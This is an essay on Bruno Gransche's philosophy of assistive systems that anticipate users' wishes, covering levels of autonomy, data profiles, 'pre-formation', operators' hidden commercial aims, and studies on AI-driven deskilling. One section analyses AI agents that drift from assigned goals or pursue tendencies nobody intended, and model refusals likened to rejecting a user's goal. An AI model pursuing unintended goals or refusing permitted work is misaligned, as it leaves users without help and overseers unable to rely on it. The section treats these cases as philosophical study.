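# Bruno Gransche on assistive systems that anticipate users' wishes

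## Which decisions does Gransche think people can hand over to machines?

Bruno Gransche is a German philosopher of technology. He studies systems that learn what their users like and then arrange things for them, from the lighting in the living room to the route to work. Such systems entered ordinary households in the 2010s. A cook who practises with a kitchen knife improves while the knife stays the same, but a learning system also gets better at dealing with its user. Gransche asks how this affects people, especially their ability to decide what they want. His answer rests on a distinction between decisions that people can pass to a machine and a kind of decision that, he holds, they cannot pass on at all.

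Gransche worked as a philosopher and foresight expert at the Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research in Karlsruhe until 2016. He joined the University of Siegen in 2017 and had moved to the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) by August 2023. He appears to still be there, since KIT's practical philosophy group listed him in November 2025 under the project LeDiLe (Lifeforms in a Digitalized Lifeworld). He leads that project, and in *Rethinking AI with Transformative Philosophy* (2024) he describes how it built a programme to teach the philosophy of technology to managers in technology companies. PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, also lists him as co-editor with Jacqueline Bellon of *Technology Socialisation?*, a collection on social appropriateness in artificial systems.

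Gransche makes most of his argument about delegation in two texts, the chapter "Handling Things That Handle Us", in Heather Wiltse's collection *Relating to Things* (2020), and the paper *Normgiving Technology?* (2024). Both draw on a 2014 German study about autonomy and control in new kinds of human–machine interaction, which he wrote with the philosopher Christoph Hubig and others.

An assistance system is a technical system that takes over tasks or choices for a user. The examples in the 2020 chapter are Amazon's Echo loudspeaker with its voice service Alexa, Apple's Siri, the social robots Jibo and Pepper, and Romeo, a prototype robot for the home. Cars and houses also count once they are automated enough. Unlike an older navigation device, which did one job, Alexa takes on whatever jobs developers add, from ordering food to keeping a diary, and adapts to the person using it. Gransche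 warned that the products could not yet do what their makers advertised, but he thought it was clear where they were heading.

### Three levels of autonomy

In Gransche's simple model of action, a person wants to reach a goal, usually has a plan for reaching it, and tries some means. His three levels of autonomy follow this order. Normative autonomy is the freedom to choose one's goals and to accept or reject goals set by others. Strategic autonomy is the freedom to choose a plan for reaching a goal, whoever set it. Operative autonomy is the freedom to choose and use the means of carrying out the plan.

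On the normative level, accepting a goal matters as much as inventing one. Most people take their goals from role models or society, which Gransche finds acceptable as long as they adopt those goals as their own. People accept goals even under coercion. Someone who hands over money at gunpoint has accepted the goal of not being shot, and handing over the money is the means to it.

People can delegate parts of the operative and strategic levels to a machine, and some machines can hand those parts back. Three examples in the chapter show how far the delegation can go.

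A blacksmith or carpenter wants to make good products and earn a living from them. The craftsman decides how to find customers, which raw materials to buy and which methods to use, then does the work by hand, controlling the pressure and angle of each stroke. Gransche classes this relation, in which the craftsman hands nothing over to the tools, as using tools.

The driver of a modern but not highly automated car decides where to go, when and why. The driver also makes most of the strategic decisions, including which car to take and what type of road to use. A navigation assistant then chooses among roads of that type, according to settings for speed, traffic or scenery, so the machine already makes a small part of the strategic decisions. It does much more on the operative level, where the car regulates acceleration, steering force and brake pressure, partly through preset programs such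 as an economy mode and partly through sensors, as when the anti-lock brakes cut in. Gransche calls this operating a machine.

In a highly automated car or home, the person becomes something like the conductor of an orchestra. A conductor sets the tempo and overall sound, listens, and accepts or corrects what the players do, but leaves the bowing and the choice of reed to them. The passenger of a highly automated car names a destination and leaves every further choice to the system. The inhabitant of a smart home asks for a "wellness mode" or a "work mode". The home combines its factory programming (for example, that dim light relaxes people) with what it has learned about this inhabitant, and uses sensor feedback to adjust the result. In both cases, the person has delegated the operative level and much of the strategy.

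Comparing the passenger to a conductor somewhat overstates what the passenger can do. Gransche takes the comparison from the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who wrote in 1958 that people should stand among their machines as a conductor stands among musicians. In the passage Gransche quotes, Simondon adds that the conductor can direct the players only because he can interpret the piece as they do, and with similar intensity. A passenger who has never driven does not meet this condition. That passenger can still reject a destination, but is in a poor position to judge how the car gets there.

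In a smart home, the inhabitant may choose the goal "Make me feel relaxed", but the system decides whether that means silence, music or a warm room on a given evening. By interpreting a vague goal, the system also sets part of it, so the border between strategy and goals is less clear than the three levels suggest. The vaguer the instruction, the more of the goal the inhabitant hands over along with the plan.

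### Why Gransche calls machine autonomy a metaphor

The word autonomy joins the Greek words for self and law. It first described states that made their own laws, free of foreign rule. Immanuel Kant applied it to persons, who are autonomous when they both make the law they live by and are subject to it. Engineers later applied it to machines. Gransche argues that the word kept only part of its meaning each time it was applied to something new. A robot may resemble an autonomous person in running for a while without supervision and adjusting to its surroundings, but it does not consider a law and bind itself to it. Following the French philosopher Paul Ricœur, Gransche therefore treats "this robot is autonomous" as a metaphor. The robot is like an autonomous being in some respects, but it is literally heteronomous, which means that it runs on rules set by others.

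Much of Gransche's argument depends on the difference between selecting and deciding. An autopilot that picks the best route compares the available routes against criteria that its designers supplied. In Gransche's view, it has no problems of its own to solve because it does not prefer one state of the world to another, so "best" means best by someone else's standard. The result is still a selection, even if it surprises the designers. He thinks the same is true of machine learning, because a learning system can change its own criteria only under rules of learning that also came from outside.

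Gransche illustrates literal autonomy with an imaginary car that does not want to go to Munich today, because it would rather enjoy the vibration of revving its engine to 4,000 revolutions a minute, or take the day off. An ordinary self-driving car can choose between the fastest and the shortest route to Munich, but this car can question whether to go there at all. Gransche remarks that such a car would be nonsensical and no longer useful. This is fair, and it explains why no manufacturer would want to build one, but it does not show that building one is impossible.

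Gransche draws on the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception. Gransche does not deny that people follow rules mechanically much of the time, but a person can judge that a rule is valid for everyone and still suspend it for themselves in a single case. He writes that no robot could make that judgement. Even someone who obeys out of fear or a lack of imagination differs from a machine for which rejecting the rule "is not an option by design".

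Engineers' scales of machine autonomy often blur the distinction. At the top of Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's ten-step scale of 1978, the computer does the whole job if it "decides" to, then tells the human if it "decides" to do so. In 2002 Bruce Clough of the US Air Force Research Laboratory even attributed free will to autonomous systems. Gransche places many such scales entirely within the strategic and operative levels. He still uses the word "autonomy" for those two levels so that philosophers and engineers can keep talking to each other, but admits that this invites misunderstanding.

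The word "autonomous" matters to Gransche because it affects who is held responsible. If a voice assistant literally made its own laws, its makers could blame it when something went wrong. If it follows other people's laws, users can ask who those people are and what entitles them to make the rules.

### Can a machine set goals?

Gransche qualifies his claim that people can never delegate the choice of goals. In the 2020 chapter, he reserves the normative level for humans "for now and in principle", but in a footnote he makes the principle depend on how feasible one thinks artificial consciousness is. He had no doubt that it was impossible as things stood. In *Normgiving Technology?* he sets the question aside as speculative, though later in the text he calls the arrival of literally autonomous machines highly unlikely or outright impossible. *Rethinking AI with Transformative Philosophy*,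 from the same year, notes that the debate over whether AI could be a moral agent has reopened.

The argument needs two premises, that accepting a goal as one's own requires consciousness and that machines cannot be conscious. Gransche supports the first by noting that "own" must refer to an identity, to someone whose goal it is. Hubig, whom Gransche quotes, argues more exactly that a machine may contain a representation of its rules, and even of itself as the bearer of that representation, but does not represent itself as the one who accepts or rejects the rules. Neither explains in these texts why that last step should require consciousness and could not come from a richer model of itself. Gransche mentions "fundamental reasons" why machines cannot be conscious but does not set them out, so a reader who thinks conscious machines are possible has little reason to accept the word "never".

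"Delegate" is also ambiguous. Suppose someone asks an assistant to decide how they should spend their free evenings, and then does what it proposes. By the reasoning of the gunpoint case, this person has adopted the goal of following the assistant, and everything after that is strategy, so they have delegated no goal. On this reading, the claim that people cannot delegate their goals would hold whatever machines did. But it isn't very reassuring, because a person could keep full normative autonomy and hardly ever use it. Gransche is aware of this, and his worry about the loss of skill starts here.

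AI agents are a more practical test of the scheme. The agents of 2025 and 2026 run on language models and work through long tasks with little supervision. An agent told to fix a faulty program will set itself goals, in the everyday sense, such as reproducing the fault, then writing a test for it, then finding the relevant documentation. It may drop a goal that proves unproductive and pass others to other agents.

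In Gransche's terms they exercise strategic autonomy, and far more of it than the smart homes he had in mind. Each subgoal is a means to the repair, which somebody else ordered. Subgoals need no new category, because the 2020 chapter already takes from Hegel the point that an end can serve as the means to a higher end. Chains of agents don't need one either, since Gransche cites with approval a definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology under which an unmanned system may receive its goals from a human operator or from another system, and in both cases the goals come from outside.

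Refusals are harder to reconcile with Gransche's account. Many current models decline certain requests, which looks like a mild version of the Munich car. Gransche could answer that developers trained them to decline, so the model follows the developer's rule over the user's wish. But training can also leave an agent with a tendency that neither its developer nor its user wanted. He would then have to rely on the argument about learning, that the rules of training came from outside. But every person's upbringing also came from outside, and Gransche himself insists that the origin of a human goal does not matter provided the person acknowledges it. An outside origin therefore cannot by itself disqualify machines. He adds that the influences on a person contradict one another, so that following one often means defying another. But an agent with conflicting aims also has to settle them, so this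 separates people from machines only if one already grants that people settle them freely. The case then depends on acknowledgement, and therefore on the footnote about consciousness.

In 2004, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders counted goal-oriented behaviour as having goals, a standard that today's agents would meet. Gransche rightly objects that a system can steer towards a goal that someone else picked, but his objection doesn't apply to an agent whose goal nobody picked.

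Gransche's claim is best defended as a point about what refusal involves, rather than a prediction about how machines will behave. An agent that drifts from its task has no more refused its assigned goal than a car with a steering fault has refused to go to Munich. To refuse, the agent would have to recognise the goal as a demand on it and reject that demand. Observers cannot tell from behaviour alone whether this has happened, and Gransche expected machines to become very convincing at simulating it. He advises anyone who thinks they have met a truly autonomous robot to keep probing until they either expose a simulation or establish that the autonomy is real, though he does not say what would prove it.

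On this reading, the scheme is mainly about who must answer for a goal, and it still works well for that purpose when applied to agents. When an agent pursues something nobody intended, there may be no lawgiver behind that particular goal, but people still chose the agent's training and put it to work. They cannot excuse themselves by saying that the agent chose the goal itself.

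## How does a system come to anticipate a user's wishes, and whose wishes are they?

If people must answer for the goals a machine pursues, it matters where those goals come from. In Gransche's account, a system anticipates a user's wishes in four steps. It records the user's behaviour, compiles the records into a profile, predicts from the profile what the user will want, and arranges options and surroundings to match.

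### From behaviour to surroundings

The recording happens through ordinary use. Gransche points out that an Echo loudspeaker is only an interface to Alexa, a service that connects to sensors, databases and networks elsewhere. Makers advertised the learning as a feature. The manufacturer of the robot Pepper said it would memorise its owner's habits and tastes and learn "quite simply who you are". Gransche accepts the word "learning" here if it means a lasting structural change that alters how something responds to a situation. People and machines both change in that way, though he adds that machines store data and have no knowledge.

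Gransche calls the resulting profile a data shadow. It consists mainly of past behaviour, and he holds that it will never fully match the person. A system gives much more weight to what people did than to what they intended. Its records do not show whether someone acted gladly, reluctantly or under compulsion, or whether they chose the goal or merely put up with it.

Romeo, a prototype household robot, illustrates prediction and its consequences. In *Romeo2 Project*, Pandey, Gelin and colleagues describe a humanoid 1.4 metres tall, designed to live with a Mr Smith, who is elderly, visually impaired and alone. The robot builds a profile of his emotions and his interactions with it, and what it learns from conversation helps determine what its sensors look for next.

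Gransche quotes a scenario from the project in which Mr Smith, who usually naps for half an hour after his meal, has not come out of the bedroom after an hour. The robot Romeo goes in, speaks to him, gets no answer and contacts a remote assistance centre, where an operator takes control of its hand and gently shakes Mr Smith awake. Mr Smith was more tired than usual. Later that day he sits idle for a long time, and Romeo suggests things he often does, such as playing cards with a friend, reading a book or looking through the TV guide. He chooses the card game and calls his friend.

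Gransche continues the story. Since Romeo has a record of the nap, it could tell Alexa to dim the lights, block calls, close the garage, switch off the media, ignore the doorbell, cancel outside noise and heat the sheets. This is pre-formation, which means arranging a person's options and surroundings in advance according to predicted wishes. Gransche compares the result to a womb, which is warm, soft and never irritating.

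The project's version and Gransche's use the same habit differently. In the project's version, the robot checks on Mr Smith when he departs from the habit, and a false alarm only cuts his nap short. He can also refuse the card game. In Gransche's extension, the system acts on its prediction before Mr Smith has said anything, and its mistakes can go unnoticed. If he is lying awake hoping for a visitor and the house doesn't respond to the doorbell, he never learns that someone rang, and the system records another undisturbed nap.

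### What a record of behaviour leaves out

An accurate record of a user's behaviour can still mislead a system about her wishes. Suppose trains are on strike for 18 of a commuter's 20 working days. She drives to work on those 18 days and takes the train on the other two. A system that treats frequency as preference gives driving a score of 18/20, or 90 per cent, although she took the train whenever it ran.

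On a strike day, people take the car whether they love driving or hate it, so the 18 strike days are no evidence of either preference. The other two days favour the train, but only weakly, because someone who chose by tossing a coin would take the train on both days one time in four. At most, the record supports a cautious guess that she prefers the train, the opposite of what the score suggests.

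Data from more people would not correct the error. If 1,000 commuters had all travelled the same way during the same strike, their combined record would show 18,000 car journeys out of 20,000. That is still 90 per cent, and the larger sample would make the wrong conclusion seem more reliable.

Pre-formation can then add to the error. On day 21 the trains run again, but the system sets her alarm for the later time that driving allows and shows her the traffic report instead of the timetable. She wakes too late for the train and drives. The system counts this drive as evidence for its prediction, even though it helped cause it, and the score rises to 19 out of 21.

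Developers could account for the strike by adding data on which trains ran. A goal that someone has merely accepted is harder to detect. Suppose the trains run normally, but the commuter's employer wants her at work before the first one arrives. She dislikes the early start but accepts it because she needs the job. Her journeys look exactly like those of someone who enjoys driving on an empty road at five in the morning.

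### Four sources of one suggestion

Even a perfect record of one person would explain only part of what a system offers. Suppose an assistant proposes slow jazz at ten in the evening. The listener may have played jazz at that hour before, but Gransche names three other possible influences on the offer.

One source of a system's predictions about a user is the behaviour of everybody else who uses it. If most users turn to slower music late in the evening, for example, the system may suggest it to others at that hour. Gransche compares this to a project at Brown University in which many Baxter robots practised gripping objects and stored what they learned in a shared database, so that each robot could handle objects it had never touched. In the same way, what Alexa learns from one household changes what it offers in all the others.

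A narrower influence comes from people whose profiles resemble the listener's, for example in age, sex, employment, place of residence and purchases. Gransche calls them digital twins. If the twins like slow jazz, the system may offer it to a listener who has never played any. Finally, the operator may want to promote a particular album, or a record company may have paid it to do so.

The suggestion looks the same whichever of these influences produced it, and several may have acted at once, so the user can't tell which mattered most. Gransche thinks this suits the operators, who present the suggestion as the result of the user's behaviour alone. An uncritical user then responds to it in good faith, as if it reflected their own taste.

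This is slightly too sweeping. Gransche himself mentions Amazon's heading "Customers who bought this item also bought", which identifies other buyers as the source. But a shopper cannot tell from the heading how much those buyers' purchases counted, or whether Amazon moved a product up the list for its own reasons.

Gransche calls personalization "advanced stereotyping" because so much of the result comes from other people. In a footnote he says this applies mainly to the step from data to decision. The data may come from one individual, but the system needs generalisations about groups to use the data. His example is someone who has streamed *Breaking Bad*, *The Sopranos* and, for the eleventh time, a Batman film. He asks what this implies about how likely the person is to buy a smart toaster or dental insurance. The viewing history has no direct bearing on dental insurance, so only a pattern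 across many viewers could connect them.

Any guess about another person relies on generalisations, including a friend's guess about a birthday present. A profile also changes as new data arrive, while ordinary stereotypes often persist despite contrary evidence. The label "stereotype" still fits in one respect, because the system sorts people into groups that they don't know about and so can't dispute, whereas someone who gets a bad present at least knows who chose it.

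### The cunning of systems

Gransche says most about the operators' interests, and he analyzes them by adapting the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel's idea of the "cunning of reason". In Hegel's account, a purpose makes an object its means, which Hegel considers an act of force. The cunning lies in placing a second object between the purpose and the first object. The second object is also only a means, but it appears to be the end in relation to the first. Gransche derives from this a general notion of a ruse, in which someone pursues a hidden goal through an apparent one and succeeds only while the hidden goal stays hidden.

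Gransche's example is the music service Spotify, which listeners use as a means to hear music. On a page for advertisers that he consulted in 2018, the company wrote that the more users streamed, the more it learned about them, including their "moods, mindsets, tastes and behaviours". Every song therefore serves both the listener's goal of hearing it and the company's goal of gathering and selling data about the listener, who becomes a means to those sales.

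Gransche explains in a footnote that "cunning of systems" is a metaphor, and he attributes the ruse to the people who own and operate the systems, not to the software. In her introduction to the same collection, Wiltse quotes one of these people, an executive at the location-tracking company GroundTruth, who told *The New York Times* that the company studied people's movements "in order to influence what they're going to do next".

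Gransche's claim that the ruse depends on concealment is less convincing. Spotify published the sentences he quotes, and Wiltse treats it as common wisdom that people who don't pay for a product are the product. Such services kept growing anyway, so their success can't depend on general ignorance of the business model. The details are better hidden, and users rarely know which of their data a company used, for which customer, or whether a song appears on their list because someone paid for it. Wiltse notes that the scope and precision of the data collection can still shock people who knew about it in outline.

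### Proactive assistants in 2025 and 2026

The Alexa in Gransche's chapter waited for its wake word. Since then, companies have begun to sell assistants that offer information without being asked. In September 2025 OpenAI released a preview of Pulse, a ChatGPT feature, to Pro subscribers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) describes how the chatbot goes through a user's past conversations, saved memories and feedback each night, does research, and presents the results the next day on cards, which might contain ideas for dinner or the next steps in training for a triathlon. Users can also connect their email and calendar. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Pulse*, the feature works only when ChatGPT's memory is on, and users can switch off either one.

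A year later OpenAI launched dots, agents that work around the clock on their own cloud computers. In its Japanese launch announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026), OpenAI promises that a dot will learn its user's preferences, ways of thinking and standards of work, and deliver finished work before the user thinks to ask. On 2 December 2026 the company extended dots from Pro to the cheaper Plus plan. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that Plus subscribers in the United States can now also make purchases inside ChatGPT, again with their approval.

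Meta launched a rival agent called Muse in September 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presents it as an agent that helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas unprompted. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* that a user states a goal, and Muse helps draw up a plan and then pursues it, including by filling in forms and negotiating.

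In *Profoundly Proactive* (2026), the investor and blogger M.G. Siegler, who tested both products, describes assistants that monitor a user's inbox, calendar and to-do list to work out what to nudge the user about. Siegler considers these nudges essential because people who can ask for anything often don't know what to ask for, but warns that suggestions can seem "creepy" if they reveal how much information the assistant has about the user.

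These assistants carry out the first three of Gransche's steps much more thoroughly than the products he described. They are often more restrained on the fourth than his version of Romeo, since the refund and the purchases wait for the user's approval. But users can approve or reject only what the assistant shows them. OpenAI also suggests that a dot could look for flats that match a user's budget and preferences. A user shown five flats can reject them all, but has no way of knowing about a sixth that the dot left out.

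Operators also still have interests of their own. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* that Meta promises to keep conversations with Muse away from advertising. If Meta keeps the promise, advertisers lose one way to learn what users confide. But an agent that books and buys must also choose among sellers, and a promise about conversations doesn't determine how it chooses.

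### Can an assistant learn a user's reasons?

In the 2020 chapter, Gransche wrote that systems "completely miss" forced and reluctant actions. This is no longer generally true, because an assistant built on a language model can ask about them. The commuter can tell it that she drove only because of the strike, or that she hates starting early. Pulse already asks some questions like this, such as whether a traveller prefers family-friendly hotels, unusual experiences or low prices.

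Some evidence suggests that assistants become more useful when users tell them what they want. Many of the students who tested Pulse for OpenAI found it useful only after telling it what they wanted to see. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, a study on Google DeepMind's website, 16 people spent a week with AI partners that offered unprompted suggestions as they wrote. The participants set the partners' roles and timing themselves, and the suggestions worked well only when they fit what the writer was trying to do at that moment and left the writer in control. One company's account of its testers and a one-week trial are weak evidence, but both suggest that past behaviour alone is a poor guide to what people want.

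Asking users what they want partly defeats the purpose of anticipation, however, which is meant to save them the trouble of explaining themselves. OpenAI introduced Pulse as a remedy for chatbots that always leave the next step to the user. An assistant that asked about every car journey would soon become a nuisance, so it will guess most of the time, and it can't determine in advance when it should ask instead.

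What a user tells the assistant also becomes part of the data shadow and can go out of date. OpenAI admits that Pulse may offer tips for a project the user has already finished. A commuter who explains in March that she drives to save time may care more about money by June. Gransche's objection then applies to what she said as well as to her past journeys, because the system is acting on what she wanted earlier.

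A system can also recognize a wish but give something else priority. In a demonstration dialogue that Pandey and colleagues programmed for the robot Romeo, the user wanted to read a book, but the robot's memory showed that he had ignored his medicine, so it urged him to take the medicine first. Most people would probably want that from a care robot. But the designers set this priority according to their view of what was good for him, and he could have changed it by explaining his reasons to the robot only if they had allowed for that.

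Conversation helps least when other people influence the assistant's suggestions. A user may explain their reasons perfectly and still get a suggestion influenced more by their digital twins or a paying customer. They can ask the assistant why it proposed a particular flat, but they have no independent way to check its answer.

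## Why might getting what one wants weaken the ability to choose?

Gransche would worry about the user even if an assistant always guessed the user's wishes correctly and had no paying customer to please. People learn what they can do, and what is worth doing, partly by aiming at one thing and getting another, and a perfect assistant would deprive them of that experience.

### Learning from the realization gap

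In his 2020 chapter on skill, Gransche reduces action to the formula M → E, meaning that to reach an end E, a person tries a means M. He then distinguishes the means and end a person imagines before acting (Mi → Ei) from the means the person actually uses and the end they actually reach (Me → Ee).

Gransche gives the example of a sculptor who wants to copy Michelangelo's *David*. The imagined end is a statue that looks just like the original. The actual end is whatever stands in the studio when the sculptor stops, which will be a convincing copy only if he is a virtuoso forger. Gransche calls the difference between the two ends the realization gap. The result always falls short of what the sculptor intended, for example in the proportions of a hand, and always includes things he didn't intend, such as marble dust all over the floor.

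The sculptor can study the gap to find out whether he misjudged his tools or chose a goal he could not reach. Next time he may pick a finer chisel or an easier statue. Gransche holds that learning means narrowing the gap, and that practice is "nothing else than gap exposure". Skills fade without practice, though he allows that people also lose them for other reasons.

Gransche also treats the size of the gap between what a person imagined and the result as a measure of skill, which works only while the goal stays the same. A sculptor who gives up on the *David* and carves a plain cube will have a much smaller gap without having improved. Gransche fears that assistants will encourage people to close the gap this way, by revising what they want to match the result, instead of bringing the result closer to what they imagined.

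A learning system, unlike a hand tool, can also narrow the gap by changing itself. Gransche concludes that "the more things learn, the less we learn" about the same task. This is too general, because someone who plays against an improving chess program can also improve. Users stop learning when the system makes the attempt for them.

### From carrying out goals to choosing them

Gransche applies the same reasoning to the choice of goals. Choosing a means requires judging what suits the plan, and choosing a plan requires judging what will work well. Choosing a goal requires judging what is feasible and what is worth having. He regards all these judgements as skills that people can train or neglect.

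A wish also takes time to form, and a suggestion may arrive first. A woman who comes home on Friday evening with no plans might be bored for ten minutes, remember a cousin she hasn't seen since spring, and ring him. If her assistant already has a film waiting, she may never think of him.

When the system suggests a film to a user who has formed no wish of her own, she has nothing to compare it with. The system presents the film as a result of her own preferences, and she concludes that she wanted to watch a film. In Gransche's terms, the actual end has dictated the imagined one. If this happens every time, she always gets what she wants and never discovers that she was wrong. Pre-formation, which arranges her surroundings to fit her past choices, makes her even less likely to form a different wish. Gransche describes the extreme case, in which people neither need to improve nor are able to,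 as having "no future at all".

The argument is weakest at this last step. A realization gap shows that a result differs from a plan, but it doesn't show whether the plan was worth pursuing. A sculptor might make a flawless *David* and discover that copying bores him. The woman might get exactly the film she accepted and still find the evening dull. Both would have learned something about their wishes even though the result matched what they had imagined.

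Gransche says the gap also reveals which goals are desirable, but he doesn't explain how. His best reply would be that dissatisfaction teaches little to people who have no alternative in mind. The woman knows the film was dull, but not that she would have preferred to talk to her cousin. If the system detects her boredom, it may also offer something else before she works out what was missing.

### Arendt and Ortega y Gasset on empty wishes

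The idea that people can have ample means without knowing what to do with them is older than learning machines. Gransche quotes Hannah Arendt's *The Human Condition*, in which she considers how automation might free people from labour. Arendt compares this to a fairy-tale wish that is granted when "it can only be self-defeating", because, she argues, society no longer knows the higher activities that would make the freedom worth having.

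The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote in 1933 about a technician who can achieve his wishes but doesn't know how to wish, so he looks to other people for guidance. According to Ortega, the newly rich man starts by buying a car, a player piano and a phonograph because he has put others in charge of wishing for him. Gransche compares him to a conductor who has the world's best orchestra but no idea how it should sound. For users of learning systems, the "others" include their own earlier selves as well as other users.

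Neither Arendt nor Ortega shows that convenience weakens the ability to choose. In the passage from Arendt, society has already forgotten its higher purposes by the time automation arrives. Ortega's rich man may have had just as few wishes when he was poor. Gransche knowingly goes further than Ortega in claiming that technical power itself weakens people's ability to form goals. This causal claim needs evidence from people who use assistive systems.

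### How can people lose an ability that machines cannot take over?

Gransche holds that only people can set goals, so they must keep doing it however much else they delegate. If practice preserves a skill, they should keep the ability to set goals. Gransche raises this difficulty himself and answers that assistance can "stun" people's normative autonomy, their freedom to choose their own goals, even though no machine can take over that autonomy.

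The two claims are compatible if the authority to choose is separate from skill in choosing. A judge who signs every judgment her clerk drafts keeps all her authority, because the clerk has no power to decide a case. But she gets little practice in weighing evidence, and may do it badly when the clerk is away. Likewise, someone who accepts an assistant's suggestion has chosen a goal but has hardly used any skill in choosing it.

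Gransche doesn't settle how long the damage would last. His warning about lost practice suggests long-term damage, since a person who has lost a skill must practise it again. But his remarks about interruption suggest that the person may only be stunned, and should choose as well as before soon after switching off the assistant.

### What is new about borrowed goals?

Gransche accepts that people have always borrowed many of their goals. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) cites research in cultural psychology on how goals emerge while people work together with shared tools. It also cites the philosopher Martin Heidegger, who argued that tools direct attention to some features of the world and away from others. Anticipation is not new either, since wealthy people for centuries employed servants to anticipate their needs. In her introduction to the 2020 collection, Wiltse compares smart devices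 to Jeeves, P. G. Wodehouse's fictional manservant.

An assistive system's suggestions can look like the user's own taste, which makes them harder to resist than older, more open kinds of influence. A son knows when his father wants him to become a doctor, and a customer knows that a salesman wants a sale, so both can resist. Older influences also tend to conflict, which gives people practice in choosing between them.

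A single assistant that managed someone's music, shopping, travel and diary could remove many of those conflicts. But most people still use several services and talk to friends who disagree with them. Gransche's argument is therefore much stronger for a household where one system arranges the whole day than for someone who occasionally accepts a recommended song.

### Could imperfect assistants teach patience?

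In "The New Assisted Living", another chapter in Wiltse's collection, the philosopher Diane Michelfelder argues that dealing with Alexa could make people more patient and attentive. She discusses an AI researcher who asked his Echo for its dimensions and had to word the question three ways before he got the right answer. He complained that the human was learning to talk to the machine. Michelfelder replies that adults also rephrase questions for children who haven't understood them.

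According to Michelfelder, users who rephrase a question practise patience and help Alexa learn, which she considers a form of care. People also care for their cars, but a car cannot learn to do its job better, so she thinks Alexa lets users practise a wider range of virtues. But this practice reduces users' privacy, because talking to Alexa gives Amazon more recordings from inside the home.

Michelfelder examined 154 Amazon reviews from one week in 2017 and did not run an experiment. Nearly half of the reviewers who named the Echo or Alexa also used the word "love". This is evidence of affection, but it doesn't show that anyone became more patient. Michelfelder leaves open whether caring for Alexa would make people more caring towards each other.

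Her argument is closer to Gransche's than it first appears. Alexa's users can practise patience because it often gets their requests wrong and they have to rephrase them. A device that always responded correctly the first time would give them no such practice, and current assistants need much less rephrasing than the Alexa of 2017. Patience also differs from knowing what one wants, since someone could become very patient with an assistant while letting it choose every evening's entertainment.

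### Evidence about task skills

Several recent studies test whether AI affects people's ability to do a task alone. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomized experiments with 1,222 participants. In the first, one group worked on 12 fraction problems with GPT-5, which already had the answers and would supply them on request. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. The AI group solved 57 per cent of these and skipped 20 per cent, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent.

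The researchers' exclusion rule may have exaggerated the difference. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could reach three by asking for answers. The second experiment avoided this by testing everyone beforehand. The AI group solved 71 per cent of the final problems and the other group 77 per cent, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, the AI group solved 76 per cent and the other group 89 per cent.

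In the second experiment, people who mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 per cent, almost the same as the group without AI. Gransche's account would predict this, because a user who gets a hint still has to attempt the problem. But the participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may already have differed from the others.

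Each session lasted about 15 minutes, and the test followed immediately. People are unlikely to lose a skill that quickly. The AI group had also practised less on its own, and participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, so they had no financial reason to keep trying. The results therefore fit a temporary drop in effort, or a missed chance to practise, better than lasting deskilling.

A study of doctors comes closer to showing the loss of an existing skill. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced endoscopists whose clinics had introduced AI to help detect adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies done without AI, the detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent before the clinics introduced it to 22.4 per cent afterwards. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), other researchers dispute the finding because the study followed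 only 19 endoscopists, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and other measures of detection did not fall significantly.

AI can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students with access to AI scored higher on a test after a learning session than students without it, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. The evidence on task skills therefore supports a narrower claim than Gransche's, that people learn less when they let a machine replace their own attempts.

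### Evidence about choosing goals

People can lose the skill to do a task without becoming worse at running their own lives. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars. They consider losing a skill disempowering only if people need it to perceive the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on those values.

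Sharma and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for users who left moral judgements to Claude, for example by repeatedly asking whether they were in the wrong and accepting its answer. Severe cases made up fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with at least a moderate risk of distorted moral judgement got a higher share of positive ratings than average.

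The researchers found no case in the main sample in which a user had clearly adopted a judgement that conflicted with their own values, but they could detect this only if the user expressed regret in the same conversation. Gransche worries about people who don't notice that someone else has shaped their wishes, and such people would have no reason to express regret. The study also examined conversations one at a time, so it could not show whether anyone's judgement got worse over months.

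In *Optimized but Unowned*, Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) asked 470 American adults to write reflections on the past year. One group then wrote three personal goals, while the other retyped word for word three goals that GPT-5.2 had drafted from their reflections. The AI-written goals were more specific and easier to measure, but participants felt less ownership of them, averaging 4.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.2 for those who wrote their own.

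Two weeks later, 332 participants returned. Among those who had written their own goals, 72.8 per cent said they had acted on at least two, compared with 46.6 per cent of those with AI-written goals. This supports Gransche's view that people gain something by forming a goal themselves. It also counts against his claim that users mistake an offered goal for their own, because participants with AI-written goals noticed the difference and acted on the goals less.

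Participants in the experiment could easily notice that difference because they knew an AI had written the goals and they could not change them. It is easier to mistake a film recommended on one's screen for one's own choice. Chi and colleagues also relied on participants' reports of what they had done, and did not test whether using AI-written goals made participants worse at setting their own later.

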